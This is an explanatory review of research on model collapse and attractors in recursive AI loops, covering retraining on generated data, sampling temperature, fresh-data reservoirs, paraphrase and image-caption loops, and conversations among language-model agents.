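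At T = 1, temperature no longer shifts the shares. If the training errors average out, the shares move only a limited distance from where they started. For a start of 100 real samples, the limit depends on the sum 1/101² + 1/102² + ..., which is about 0.01. If the errors are always biased in the same direction, they add up in proportion to 1/101 + 1/102 + ..., which grows without limit, so even a tiny bias can eventually move the model far from the original data. Marchi and colleagues also doubt that the T = 1 condition would hold on the public web, where many models share the same data and any of them might be sampled at another temperature.

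At temperatures below 1, the loop almost always collapses to a few outputs. If training is perfect, it collapses to a single output from nearly every starting point.

At T > 1, some outputs end up with probabilities near zero, and the rest become almost equally likely. The more data the loop starts with, the more likely an output is to end up in the second group. Marchi and colleagues call this outcome "heat death", after the state in which a physical system has no differences left. The loop can keep producing a wide variety of outputs, but their frequencies no longer reflect the original data.

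These theorems describe the limit but not how quickly it is approached. For two outputs that are already close to equal, the equation implies that the remaining difference shrinks in proportion to k^−(1 − 1/T). At T = 2, the dataset has to grow fourfold to halve the difference. Accumulation therefore only slows the effect of temperature, whereas it bounds the effect of chance.

### How much fresh data helps

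Marchi and colleagues note that their results survive if a limited amount of outside data enters at each step. To see why, suppose a fraction λ of each new batch is real, and the true share of an output is p*. Its long-run share p then satisfies

p = (1 − λ) τ(p) + λ p*

For two outputs with true shares of 80% and 20%, solving this gives the following long-run shares for the less common one.

| Temperature | No fresh data | 10% fresh data |
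|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 2% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 50% | 45% |

At T = 0.5, the fresh data keeps the less common output from disappearing, but its share is only a tenth of the true value. At T = 2, the fresh data barely changes the result. The figures for T = 1 leave out the effect of chance, which matters when each generation trains on a small sample.

In *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training*, Borkar (2025) models a loop that draws a fixed number of samples at a temperature of 1 and replaces the old data each time. Without fresh data, the model ends up producing a single output, chosen at random, as in genetic drift. With any share of fresh data, however small, the model's distribution keeps fluctuating around the true one and matches it on average. Individual generations can still be narrow, and Borkar calls this milder damage "degeneration" to distinguish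 it from collapse.

Gilestro calculated that if each generation trains on m real samples and a much larger number of generated ones, the loop retains about 2m/(2m + 1) of the original diversity. One real sample per generation preserves two thirds, and ten preserve 95%, whether there are 200 generated samples or 2 million. Adding generated samples reduces the share of real data but also weakens drift, and the two effects cancel. Conservation biologists have a similar rule that one migrant per generation is enough to maintain a small population's genetic diversity.

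The rule works less well for rare items. One that makes up 1 in 10,000 of the real data has only a 63% chance of appearing in a batch of 10,000 real samples. The rule also applies only at T = 1. At other temperatures the share of fresh data does matter, because temperature affects every generated sample and generating more of them doesn't reduce the effect. Gilestro's results fit this. The image generator that concentrated on its common outputs needed about 10% real data, while the exact model needed only 5%.

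### Reservoirs of real data and of noise

*Entropy-Reservoir Bregman Projection* (Chen, 2025) explains in general terms what keeps such loops varied. In each round, the training target is a mixture of the model's own samples and an "entropy reservoir", a high-entropy distribution. If the reservoir makes up a share λ of the mixture and has an entropy of at least s, the mixture's entropy is at least λs, and so is the next model's, apart from training error. Chen proves that without a reservoir, entropy falls to the logarithm of the number of samples or lower. This is a weak limit, since entropy can still be about 10 bits with a thousand samples.

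The guarantee concerns entropy alone, so a reservoir doesn't have to contain any information about the world. Chen's list of possible reservoirs includes real data, human feedback and web searches, but also uniform noise and the model's own output at a high temperature. The experiments used the following:

| Experiment | Reservoir | Result without it | Result with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with fixed weights, prompted with its own output | Sentences from outside text | 24 different word pairs | 46 different word pairs |
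| Language model retraining, sampled at T = 0.7 | 10% real text | Perplexity 99,108, diversity 0.42 | Perplexity 60, diversity 0.44 |
| Image generator retraining | 20% real images | Class entropy 1.30 | Class entropy 2.20 |
| Program learning from rewards | Uniform noise | Stuck at the smaller reward | Reached the larger reward |

The image experiment ran for 60 generations on handwritten digits. A separate classifier with fixed weights identified the digits in each batch, and Chen calculated the entropy of the digit counts. Ten equally common digits would have an entropy of 2.30 in natural-log units. An entropy of 1.30 corresponds to fewer than four equally common digits, and 2.20 to about nine. The generator's training measures stayed low while the images deteriorated into blurs. The experiment is good evidence that real images stabilize the loop, but it provides no evidence about noise.

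The retraining experiment with text shows more clearly that random sampling can keep output varied while the model gets worse at predicting human text. Diversity was measured as the share of two-word sequences that were unique. After nine rounds, it was almost the same with and without real text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts human text, and a score of 60 means that it does as badly as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely tokens. Without real text, average perplexity was worse than if the model had given every token in its vocabulary the same probability. The size of the damage varied enormously between runs, so the exact figure means little.

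Only the last experiment used noise as its reservoir, and its loop wasn't closed because the program received a reward from its environment. The noise helped the program leave a small reward and find a larger one.

Benati, Londei and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Model Collapse through Dreaming Learning*, did test the model's own high-temperature output. Their system moved between ten states with fixed probabilities, which a small network learned from 20,000 observations. Each generation then added 5,000 steps sampled at T = 0.7 to the accumulated data. Over 5,000 generations the network became steadily more predictable, as if the system were settling into a fixed cycle. Accumulating data didn't stop this, as Marchi and colleagues' theorem for low temperatures would lead us to expect.

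The researchers then had the network also train on its own samples at T = 1.5, a step they call dreaming. The drift stopped, and the long-run frequencies of the states came out more than a hundred times closer to the true ones by a standard measure of error. The model's own noise offset the low temperature elsewhere in the loop, which prevented narrowing for as long as the experiment ran. The balance wasn't exact, and the network settled on a system in which the current state's influence fades faster than in the real one.

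Dreaming helped larger models less. After 15 generations at T = 0.8, GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, reached a perplexity of about 1,960 without dreaming and about 980 with it. For a smaller language model, most of the improvement came from sampling at T = 1. Its error on human text grew about 90 times faster per generation at T = 0.7 than at T = 1.

Low-temperature damage can also go unnoticed at first. In *Silent Collapse*, Zhang (2026) retrained a small model on children's stories that it had generated at T = 0.7. The entropy of the model's predictions had halved by the fourth generation in the median run, but its perplexity on real stories didn't rise sharply until the sixth. GPT-2 followed the same pattern. By the third generation its entropy had fallen from 3.48 to 2.12 while its perplexity had improved from 30.9 to 25.2, but by the tenth its perplexity had risen to 208.

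Zhang calls the early stage hidden contraction. Real text helped in this case. When 10% of the training data was real, GPT-2's entropy fell at first but then partly recovered, and its perplexity ended at 29.7. For the story model, Zhang also built a controller that reduced the share of generated text whenever entropy fell. The controller prevented the collapse, but a fixed share of 27% generated text did slightly better.

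### Retraining experiments at different temperatures

Several experiments have compared temperatures directly, using one temperature throughout each run. In *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) retrained two language models for nine generations on encyclopedia text. As in Liu and Han's experiment, every generation started from a fresh copy of the original model and continued passages written by people. The diversity score, out of 100, measures how little a text repeats itself, and human text scores 89. MAUVE, also out of 100, measures how closely generated text resembles human text overall.

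| Model and temperature | Diversity, start → end | MAUVE, start → end | Perplexity, start → end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, T = 0.9 | 88 → 25 | 94 → 23 | 29 → 45 |
| GPT-2, T = 1 | 95 → 99.8 | 90 → 7 | 29 → 59 |
| SmolLM2, T = 0.9 | 83 → 24 | 91 → 22 | 13 → 24 |
| SmolLM2, T = 1 | 91 → 92 | 91 → 84 | 13 → 15 |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.9 made both models far more repetitive, as the compounding of odds would suggest. At T = 1, the original distribution should last much longer under the simple model than it did for GPT-2, whose text became more varied than human writing and almost completely unlike it. SmolLM2, a more recent model, hardly changed at the same setting. A temperature of 1 is safe only if training reproduces the data faithfully, which GPT-2's training evidently did not do.

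Srivastava (2026), in *Richness Is Not Evenness*, mapped the region around T = 1 in more detail. He retrained GPT-2 for nine generations at a range of temperatures, with five runs at each, and then sampled from all the resulting models with the same settings. A high temperature makes any model's text look more varied, so keeping the final settings fixed shows what the training changed.

After nine generations at T = 1, samples of 13,000 words contained 24% fewer different words. But D, the chance that two randomly chosen words differ, rose because very common words such as "the" became less dominant. The drift model predicts that both will fall. A likely reason for the difference is that sequence generators tend to spread probability more evenly than their data, as Gilestro observed. D began to rise at a training temperature of about 0.96, while the number of different words didn't rise until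 about 1.04, so no temperature left the model's use of words unchanged.

*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) retrained groups of models on their own output and found that higher sampling temperatures improved accuracy only slightly. In the least varied group, temperatures of 1 and 2 worsened perplexity in the early rounds and improved it by a similar amount later, so the overall improvement was marginal.

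Models can change at different rates even when sampled at the same temperature. When Liu and Han gave every prompt its own random seed and sampled at T = 1, five of eight models changed only slowly. The other three, one Granite and two Qwen models, were writing incoherent text within three generations, though the share of unique four-word sequences in their output remained high.

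## Experiments with loops that rewrite one text or image

A frozen-model loop uses the same model in every round, so a text that it stops producing can come back later, unlike an output that disappears in a retraining loop. Its outputs become less varied only if the text keeps moving toward the same few outputs and seldom leaves them. How much random sampling changes this depends on how likely the loop is to move from one output to another.

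### The loop as a Markov chain

Geng and colleagues treat every possible sentence as a state that the loop can be in. For a given model, instruction and temperature, there is a fixed probability P(s′|s) that the model rewrites sentence s as sentence s′. The model sees only the current sentence, so earlier rounds make no further difference. A process with this property is a Markov chain. If X lists the probabilities of the starting sentences and the table P lists all the rewriting probabilities, the probabilities after n rounds are

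X Pⁿ

A loop that translates a sentence into French and back has one table for each direction, and multiplying the two gives the table for a full round.

A recurrent class is a set of sentences that the chain can't leave once it enters, and it keeps returning to every sentence in the set. All other sentences are transient, so the chain eventually leaves them for good. Under greedy decoding, each sentence has exactly one successor. If sentences have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, so the loop must eventually return to an earlier sentence and then repeat the same cycle forever. The sentences with "begin" and "start" form a cycle of two. A fixed point is a cycle of one, where the model returns a sentence unchanged.

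At any temperature above zero, every token has some probability of being sampled, so in principle any sentence can lead to any other, and all sentences belong to one recurrent class. An attractor in such a loop is therefore only a group of outputs where the chain stays for a long time.

A top-p cutoff can make an attractor impossible to escape again, because it removes unlikely tokens altogether. If the only way out of a cycle is a word with a probability of 0.05, and the usual word has 0.95, then with p = 0.9 the software keeps only the usual word and the loop can't escape. At T = 2 the probabilities become 0.81 and 0.19, so both words survive the cutoff if the software applies the temperature first. In this case, a higher temperature makes new outputs reachable, rather than only helping the loop reach them sooner.

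### A loop with two attractors

Suppose an image loop has only two attractors, lighthouses (A) and cathedrals (B). In each round there is a 1% chance of a switch from A to B and a 2% chance of a switch from B to A. If a is the chance that the loop is at A in one round, then its chance of being there in the next round is

0.99a + 0.02(1 − a) = 0.97a + 0.02

If the loop is run once from A and once from B, the 0.02 is the same for both runs, so the difference between their chances of being at A is multiplied by 0.97 each round. This difference is the remaining effect of the starting point, and it halves in about 23 rounds. If the switching chances are 10% and 15%, the factor is 0.75 and the difference halves in between two and three rounds.

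| | Switching chances of 1% and 2% | Switching chances of 10% and 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds for the trace to halve | 23 | 2.4 |
| Average stay at A, in rounds | 100 | 10 |
| Long-run share of time at A | 67% | 60% |
| Chance that a run from A is still there throughout 15 rounds | 86% | 21% |

*On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text* (2026) proves more generally that the trace fades exponentially under repeated rewriting, at a rate set by the "spectral gap". This gap is 1 minus the second-largest eigenvalue of the table P. In the two-attractor loop, it is the sum of the switching chances, 0.03 or 0.25. Bottlenecks between groups of texts make the gap small.

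The more random loop changes subject every few rounds and looks livelier, but it still shows only lighthouses and cathedrals. It also loses information about its starting prompt roughly ten times as fast. A third subject can appear only if the added randomness makes it reachable, as in the top-p example.

The same loop shows why Geng and colleagues find that diversity can rise or fall. In the long run, the slower version is at A two thirds of the time, which gives an entropy of 0.92 bits. The entropy of the outcome rises from 0 to 0.92 bits if every run starts at A, but falls from 1 bit to 0.92 if half the runs start at each attractor.

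Entropy is guaranteed not to fall only if every column of the table P adds up to 1, as every row does. The probabilities of moving to a given sentence would then have the same total as the probabilities of moving from it. Language models don't meet this condition, since many awkward sentences lead to the same smooth one and few lead back. Under greedy decoding, each starting sentence has only one outcome, so the entropy over a set of starting sentences can never rise. In a loop with a fixed instruction, any increase must therefore come from the random draws.

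Geng and colleagues also prove that two sets of starting probabilities never become easier to tell apart as the rounds go on. This is the data processing inequality again, and it holds whether entropy rises or falls.

### Rephrasing for 50 and 500 rounds

Geng and colleagues took 150 opening sentences from each of their three collections and had four models rephrase them for 50 rounds. They ran each model with greedy decoding and with sampling at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9. The greedy runs usually reached a fixed point or a short cycle within a few rounds. The sampled runs took longer to repeat a sentence and produced many more distinct ones.

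A distinct sentence need not say anything new. With sampling, the model Llama-3.1-8B gradually expanded "We begin with a prologue" into a 36-word sentence about how the prologue sets the stage, provides background and lays "a solid foundation" for later events. This is a clear case of pseudo-novelty, because the additions would fit almost any prologue and none of them came from the book. At the same settings, Qwen2.5-7B was still alternating between "begin" and "start" in round 50.

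When GPT-4o mini repeatedly translated a sentence into French and back, the result was much like the two-attractor loop. For ten rounds the English version had Elizabeth reading Darcy's letter with "a mix of emotions". In round 11 this became "a mixture of emotions", and by round 19 it was "a mix" again. Google Translate, which gives nearly the same output every time for the same input, varied less over repeated translations than GPT-4o mini.

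Longer texts gave the models more to vary. For GPT-4o mini with sampling, each extra word in a starting sentence from the book collection was associated with about one more distinct version over 50 rounds. When Geng and colleagues used whole paragraphs, exact repeats were uncommon, partly because ten sentences with two possible wordings each can form 1,024 different paragraphs. Individual sentences still recurred often, and "I don't think so" appeared in all 50 rounds of one run.

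To check whether 50 rounds were enough, the researchers extended the sampled sentence runs of GPT-4o mini to 500.

| Starting sentences | Average distinct sentences in 50 rounds | Average distinct sentences in 500 rounds | Runs with new sentences in the last 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film scripts | 24.1 | 104.2 | 67% |
| Books | 24.2 | 105.6 | 66% |
| News | 30.7 | 162.8 | 76% |

On average, the runs produced a new sentence about every two rounds at first, and every three to six rounds after round 50. By the end, between 5% and 11% of the runs had settled on three or fewer sentences.

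Geng and colleagues then estimated the table P for each run from its first half, using the sentences that occurred at least five times and treating all others as a single state. These ten or so sentences made up between 62% and 74% of the estimated long-run output. But the estimate predicted the second half of a run less well than assuming that the first half's frequencies would continue. They concluded that the runs had not settled even after 500 rounds.

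They also varied the prompts. Replacing a detailed instruction with a shorter one mattered much less than switching between greedy decoding and sampling. Alternating between prompts produced more distinct sentences than using one throughout, but some sentences still recurred exactly, as they did when the researchers alternated models. A loop that rotates through prompts in a fixed order is still a Markov chain if its state includes the current prompt, so it can have its own attractors, which may differ from those of any single prompt.

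These counts treat two sentences as different even if they differ only by a comma. They show that sampling delays exact repetition and that new wordings often keep appearing for 500 rounds, but they don't measure variety of meaning.

### Paraphrases that alternate

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, looked for near-repeats. They had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences for 15 rounds and compared each version Tᵢ with the one two rounds earlier. Their measure of difference, d, is the edit distance, which counts the single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text. The score is

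periodicity = 1 − average of d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂)

A score of 1 means every version exactly matches the one two rounds before. Scores ranged from 0.60 for Llama3-70B to above 0.8 for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-7B. A text that never changes also scores 1, so the score alone doesn't establish a cycle. Wang and colleagues therefore also compared every pair of rounds. The even-numbered versions resembled one another, and so did the odd-numbered ones, but the two groups differed.

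The researchers think the two-step pattern occurs because paraphrasing can be undone. An instruction to paraphrase pushes the model away from the current wording, and the previous version is a likely alternative. When they told a model to make each version differ from the previous two, it went into a three-step cycle, which supports this explanation. Other reversible tasks, such as translating into Chinese and back, also produced two-step cycles.

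In the temperature test, GPT-4o mini paraphrased whole paragraphs at temperatures of 0.6, 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5. Higher temperatures made the versions differ more, but the two-step pattern was visible at all four. Temperatures above 1.5 produced nonsense.

This is weaker evidence about randomness than it looks, because by default the procedure generated ten paraphrases per round and kept the most probable. If the most probable paraphrase had a 20% chance of coming up in a single draw, it would have an 89% chance of coming up at least once in ten independent draws, and the procedure would then select it. This selection rule cancels much of the randomness that a higher temperature adds. When Wang and colleagues picked one of the ten at random instead, periodicity fell. Picking the least probable one also reduced periodicity but changed the meaning more.

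In each round, they chose one of four instructions at random: paraphrase, rephrase, rewrite or polish the text. The cycle persisted. A random choice among four prompts has 2 bits of entropy per round, but the four instructions mean nearly the same thing, so they probably lead to similar outputs. Alternating among four models didn't break the cycle either.

The second test used a long prompt that asked for varied vocabulary, more complex sentences and different conjunctions. Periodicity fell from 0.80 to 0.67, which means that versions two rounds apart differed by 0.33 on average, compared with 0.68 for a direct paraphrase and its source. The cycle weakened but persisted. The prompt did change how the model rewrote the text, though it contained no facts about the subject.

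Wang and colleagues also edited 5% of the text at random after each round.

| Random edit | Periodicity |
|---|---|
| None | 0.77 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 0.73 |
| Inserting or deleting | 0.66 |
| Swapping words | 0.62 |

Synonym edits had little effect, presumably because the models were already swapping synonyms. The larger drops may overstate how much the edits disturbed the cycle. If the comparison included the edited text, two versions would differ somewhat because each had its own random edits, even if the model had undone all the earlier ones.

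More variation did have a practical use. The researchers added five rounds of paraphrases to the training data of a classifier that sorts news stories by topic. Its accuracy rose from 83.1% to 83.8% when they kept the most probable paraphrases and to 84.4% when they kept the least probable. The paraphrases didn't need to add new information to help, since examples of the same story in different words can teach a classifier to ignore wording.

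The type of attractor depends on the instruction. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5 to improve 50 machine-learning conference abstracts ten times in a row. An instruction to improve a text, unlike one to paraphrase it, allows the model to leave a good text alone, and the loop mostly reached fixed points. At temperature zero, every abstract eventually came back unchanged, after an average of 2.6 rounds. At the default temperature, 94% did, after an average of 4.7 rounds.

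A sampled loop doesn't necessarily stay at a fixed point once it reaches one. In the last round at the default temperature, only 56% of the abstracts came back unchanged, compared with 92% at temperature zero. The edits to the other abstracts averaged a little over 1% of the text. In a sample of ten abstracts from the runs at temperature zero, a separate model acting as judge preferred the final version to the original every time, so settling down was not a sign of decline here.

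An earlier experiment suggests that a higher temperature can make a loop lose its starting point faster. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, passed 20 texts through chains of 50 rewrites and measured their length, difficulty, positivity and toxicity. For each property they fitted a straight line that predicts the final value from the initial one:

final value = I + s × initial value

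They define the strength of an attractor as 1 − s and its position as I / (1 − s). A strength of 1 means the start has no effect on the end. In the two-attractor loop, if the measured property is whether the image shows A, the slope after 50 rounds is 0.97⁵⁰, or 0.22, so the strength is 0.78. With the higher switching chances, the strength is almost exactly 1.

Perez and colleagues tested temperature on one model, Llama3-8B. Higher temperatures strengthened the attractors when the model rephrased a text or took inspiration from it, but not when it continued the text. Rewording the instructions had little effect, but the task mattered a great deal, with attractors strongest for continuing a text and weakest for rephrasing it.

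### Pictures and captions

*Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* (Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau, 2025) reports the largest of these temperature experiments. The experiment connected two frozen models in a loop. Stable Diffusion XL drew a picture from a text, LLaVA described the picture in at most 50 words, and that description became the text for the next picture. The loop ran for 100 rounds.

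The researchers made the starting prompts as different from one another as they could. A search program began with 100 short scene descriptions and, over 2,000 steps, replaced the least distinctive ones with new ones that were farther from the rest. The average cosine distance between prompts reached 0.90. They then ran each prompt at seven temperatures between 0.1 and 1.3, for 700 runs in total. A prompt about a prime minister trying to win support for a fragile peace deal led first to a man in front of a newspaper, then to a library and finally to a luxurious room decorated in red.

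Temperature affected the size of each step much more than the total distance from the start. The cosine distance between one description and the next was about 0.13 at the lowest temperatures and 0.22 at the highest. After 100 rounds, the distance from the start was about 0.85 at the lowest temperatures and 0.87 at the highest. The final descriptions were almost as far from their starting points as the original prompts were from one another. Hintze and colleagues' runs show that small steps can add up to a complete change of subject, whereas *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) interpreted small steps in a similar loop as a sign of rapid convergence.

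Every run involved randomness, because the temperature applied only to the captions and the image generator started each picture from fresh random noise. The experiment therefore compares different amounts of randomness and can't show what the loop would do without any.

The main result is that the 700 runs ended in 12 shared motifs, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, palatial interiors and city streets at night. The motifs come from k-means clustering, which sorts texts into as many groups as the researcher chooses. Hintze and colleagues chose 12 using the elbow method, which means looking for the point where adding another group stops making the groups much tighter.

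When the researchers clustered each temperature separately, the same method gave 14 to 20 groups. They see the lower number for the pooled runs, 12, as evidence that all temperatures lead to the same attractors. But if all 700 endpoints fell into 12 tight, well-separated groups, no subset of 100 could contain more than 12. The number 12 therefore depends on the method and shouldn't be read as a count of natural categories. Some of the groups are also very broad, such as "natural landscapes and animals with dramatic lighting".

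There is good evidence for a weaker convergence than the paper's abstract claims when it calls the endpoints "nearly identical". Starting prompts with little in common led to recognizably similar pictures, and each motif appeared at every temperature tested. A more direct test of narrowing would compare the average distance between the endpoints with the 0.90 between the starting prompts, since this doesn't require choosing a number of clusters.

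The varied prompts affected only the start of each run. The captioning instruction stayed the same and asked for "vivid, artistic terms", which may partly explain the storms and dramatic lighting. The researchers also paired four image generators with four captioning models and ran each pair from 40 prompts. These loops also ended in clusters of similar pictures, though the clusters varied somewhat from pair to pair. The choice of captioning model explained 13.6% of the variation in step size, while the choice of image generator explained only 0.2%.

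A few runs went on for 1,000 rounds. The paper reports that the picture at round 100 seemed to keep reappearing, which suggested a stable attractor, but the researchers did not analyze these runs systematically. Its limitations section mentions occasional transitions between states. According to a news release reproduced by Milton in *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer*, the pictures became consistent after about 100 rounds but sometimes switched suddenly to another generic motif several hundred rounds later.

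Both descriptions fit a loop with rare switches. If the chance of leaving a motif is 0.2% per round, a run that has reached one has an 82% chance of staying there for the next 100 rounds, but about an 86% chance of switching at least once over 1,000 rounds. A switch from sports to horses still adds no information about the world that the two models didn't already contain.

Vats, Crandall and Goree (2026), in *A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models*, compared loops with and without noise. In one of the noisy loops, a frozen diffusion model drew each image from features of the previous one. Its images drifted quickly from the originals at first and then leveled off, which the researchers interpret as a chain whose long-run behavior doesn't depend on its start. They also ran CycleGAN, which converts photographs of horses into zebras and back with little or no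 noise. Its runs ended in separate groups of images. The Markov-chain account predicts this contrast, though the leveling off alone doesn't prove that the diffusion loop had lost every trace of its start.

### Delay, prevention and the length of a run

Random draws clearly delay exact repetition. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, sampling roughly doubled the time until a text first came back unchanged, and many of Geng and colleagues' runs produced new sentences for hundreds of rounds. There is much less evidence that randomness delays the approach to an attractor. In Hintze and colleagues' runs, step sizes leveled off after about 20 rounds at every temperature. Perez and colleagues found stronger attraction at higher temperatures in two of their three tasks. In conversations between models, Kong and colleagues found that variety of meaning neither rose nor fell steadily with temperature.

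Whether randomness prevents narrowing depends on what counts as narrow. The table P in a frozen-model loop never changes, so the long-run mixture of outputs it implies doesn't change either. If a higher temperature makes that mixture more even, the extra entropy is permanent. In the two-attractor loop, the long-run entropy is 0.92 bits with the lower switching chances and 0.97 bits with the higher ones. The claim that random variation can only delay narrowing is therefore false for entropy. But the additional entropy in this loop comes only from switching between lighthouses and cathedrals.

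An experiment of limited length often can't establish whether a loop has been prevented from settling or only delayed. Wang and colleagues ran 15 rounds, too few to distinguish a permanent cycle from one that the loop leaves every few hundred rounds. In Geng and colleagues' experiment, runs that are still producing new sentences after 500 rounds might continue indefinitely or might settle after 5,000.

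A possible third answer, that loops are trapped below some critical temperature and free above it, has the same problem. *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation* (Du and Tanaka-Ishii, 2026) illustrates the idea with a point that moves around a plane. Each random step pulls the point left or right, and a pull toward one side becomes more likely the more time the point has spent there. Above a critical temperature the point keeps crossing between the sides, but below it an early imbalance grows until the point is trapped on one side.

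Du and Tanaka-Ishii offer this only as a qualitative picture. It also relies on a memory of the whole past, which a loop lacks if it passes on only its latest text. It fits a single long piece of writing better, because the model samples each word based on all the previous ones. When a small Qwen model continued a text on the philosopher Heidegger for 1,000 tokens at T = 0.7, only 8% of the continuations avoided collapsing into repetition or near-repetition. With continuations of 4,000 tokens, only 6% avoided it even at T = 1, so the apparent threshold depends on the length.

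Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, explains why by calculating the chance of escape from a repeated phrase. Suppose that at one point in the phrase, the next word is 55 times as likely as its only rival at T = 1. Lowering T to 0.5 squares the odds, to about 3,000 to 1. If the model can leave the phrase only at that point, it repeats the phrase about 55 times on average before escaping at T = 1, and about 3,000 times at T = 0.5.

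GPT-2 also became more likely to continue a phrase the more times it had repeated it. Measured at the point in the phrase where the model was least likely to continue it, the odds of continuing rose from about 1.4 to 1 in the second repetition to 10 to 1 in the sixth and 38 to 1 in the twentieth. In most cases the odds then leveled off. If they stop rising, a long enough run is certain to escape the loop at any temperature above zero. GPT-2 had an even chance of escaping within one repetition at a temperature of 0.67, and within 1,024 repetitions at 0.40.

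## Experiments with models that talk to each other

Models in a conversation can use earlier messages and respond to one another, whereas a model in a rewriting loop receives only the latest text. This gives randomness and prompts more ways to change the direction of the text. Kong and colleagues tested whether this keeps a closed conversation varied. Their agents kept using new words but stayed fairly close to their starting subjects, and no temperature or prompt reliably changed this.

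### Three agents without a topic

In the standard setup, three copies of one model talked for 200 rounds. Each agent's prompt contained a name, a statement that the agent existed in "an infinite space with no constraints or rules", and an invitation to do anything it liked, alone or with the others. The agents spoke in random order at a temperature of 0.9, with at most 200 tokens per message. If a separate model classified a message as addressed to the other agents, they received it and each replied once. The agents saw the most recent rounds, plus older messages that the software retrieved from a database as relevant. They had no task and no outside input except their prompts.

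Kong and colleagues used ten models in all, adding newer ones such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 when they revised the paper. Most conditions had three runs per model, and some standard runs lasted 1,000 rounds.

The researchers divided each transcript into windows of ten rounds and computed an embedding for each. Their main measure, within-run semantic diversity, is the cosine distance between a window and the first window of the same run. Cross-run semantic diversity is the distance between windows at the same position in two separate runs.

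Vocabulary grew throughout the conversations. The distance from the first window rose early and then leveled off. In the first nine long runs, this distance averaged about 0.25 over the last 50 windows. In the second half of the long runs, it changed by 0.001 per 100 rounds, which is indistinguishable from no change.

This contrast between words and meanings is less striking than it looks, because any conversation that settles on a subject would show rising vocabulary and level semantic distance. The running count of different words keeps growing even if the speakers' habits never change, since rare words take a long time to turn up. A word that makes up 1 in 100,000 of the words someone says has a 10% chance of appearing in the first 10,000 words and a 63% chance of appearing in the first 100,000. Semantic distance from the start of the conversation doesn't accumulate like this.

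The main measure also doesn't measure the range of ideas the agents covered. A conversation that jumped to a new subject in the second window and stayed there would score high, while one that explored ten aspects of its opening subject could score low. Kong and colleagues call their result "semantic collapse", but the distance didn't fall over time.

Two other measures are better evidence of narrowing, because neither uses the first window as a reference point. One came from a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together and estimates how much of each window belongs to each topic. The researchers used those shares to calculate an effective number of topics, which would be 2 for a window split evenly between two topics. This number fell from 2.38 in the first 100 rounds to 1.65 in the last 100, as the largest topic's share rose from 71% to 84%. The decline appeared whether they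 set the model to find 10 topics or 50, and with every random starting point they tried.

The other measure was the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct meanings a set of texts contains. For ten snippets of 16 tokens each, it fell from 7.2 in the first third of a conversation to 7.0 in the last third. The conversations clearly narrowed in topic, but short snippets stayed almost as varied.

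### The comparison with Reddit

Kong and colleagues sampled 2,000 Reddit threads to find out whether people also stay this close to their starting point. They measured how far each comment was from the first in its thread and did the same for the models' messages.

| | People on Reddit | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of message 2 from message 1 | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| Distance of message 92 from message 1 | 0.75 | 0.46 |

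The gap was already present at the second message and was smaller by the ninety-second, so it can't have built up over a long conversation. Message length accounts for some of the gap, since statistical adjustments for length reduced the average from 0.33 to between 0.21 and 0.25.

A second comparison matched the subject and the amount of text. The researchers picked six questions at random from the forum AskReddit, had the agents discuss them, and compared 20,000 tokens of each discussion with 20,000 tokens of the original thread. The average distance from the start was 0.51 for people, 0.43 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.41 for GPT-4o mini, 0.35 for Phi-4 and 0.28 for GPT-5.6 Luna. People scored higher than the models' average on all six questions. By the Vendi score, the human threads became slightly more varied as they went on, while the models' conversations became slightly less varied.

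This is good evidence that the models covered less ground than people did, but it doesn't isolate the cause. Each new commenter in a Reddit thread may describe a job, a town or a childhood that nobody has mentioned yet, whereas the three agents share one set of weights. Adjusting for the number of contributors reduced the gap in distance only from 0.14 to 0.13, but that adjustment can't account for the different things people know. Kong and colleagues present Reddit as a point of reference, not as a standard for all human conversation.

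### Temperature and nonsense

The 36-fold growth in vocabulary mentioned earlier occurred with Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft. Its average distance from the start was 0.15 at temperature 0 but only 0.02 at temperature 2. These figures come from separate conversations at the two temperatures, not from the beginning and end of one conversation.

Kong and colleagues note that the text at T = 2 turned into gibberish, which could explain both figures. Random strings of letters count as new words, and long stretches of nonsense have much the same embedding. The figures therefore may not show that randomness produced new words and destroyed meaning.

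A simple calculation shows how strong this second effect can be. The embedding of a long window works roughly like an average of the embeddings of its parts. Suppose any two snippets of nonsense have a cosine similarity of 0.4. The average of 30 such snippets then has a similarity to the average of 30 others of

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6/30) = 0.95

so the two windows are only 0.05 apart, even if they have no sentence in common. The cross-run results fit this explanation. Compared with the default temperature, separate runs at T = 2 were closer together by 0.34 for Phi-4 and by 0.25 for GPT-4o mini. Extra randomness would normally be expected to drive separate runs apart.

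In another arm of the experiment, nonsense raised the score instead of lowering it. The researchers trained a Qwen model during its conversations and rewarded it for messages that were far in meaning from earlier ones. Its distance from the first window rose by 0.40, but the later transcripts were jumbled fragments of code, Chinese and English. When they measured from the second window, the increase was only 0.09 and could have been due to chance. The trained model degenerated after the start, so its nonsense was far from its opening text. At T = 2, the text was presumably nonsense from the first window on, so later text scored as close to it.

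The middle temperatures are more informative because the text stays readable. This table shows the change in average distance from the start compared with the default of T = 0.9.

| Model | T = 0 | T = 0.5 | T = 1.2 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.02 | +0.05 | +0.06 | +0.01 |
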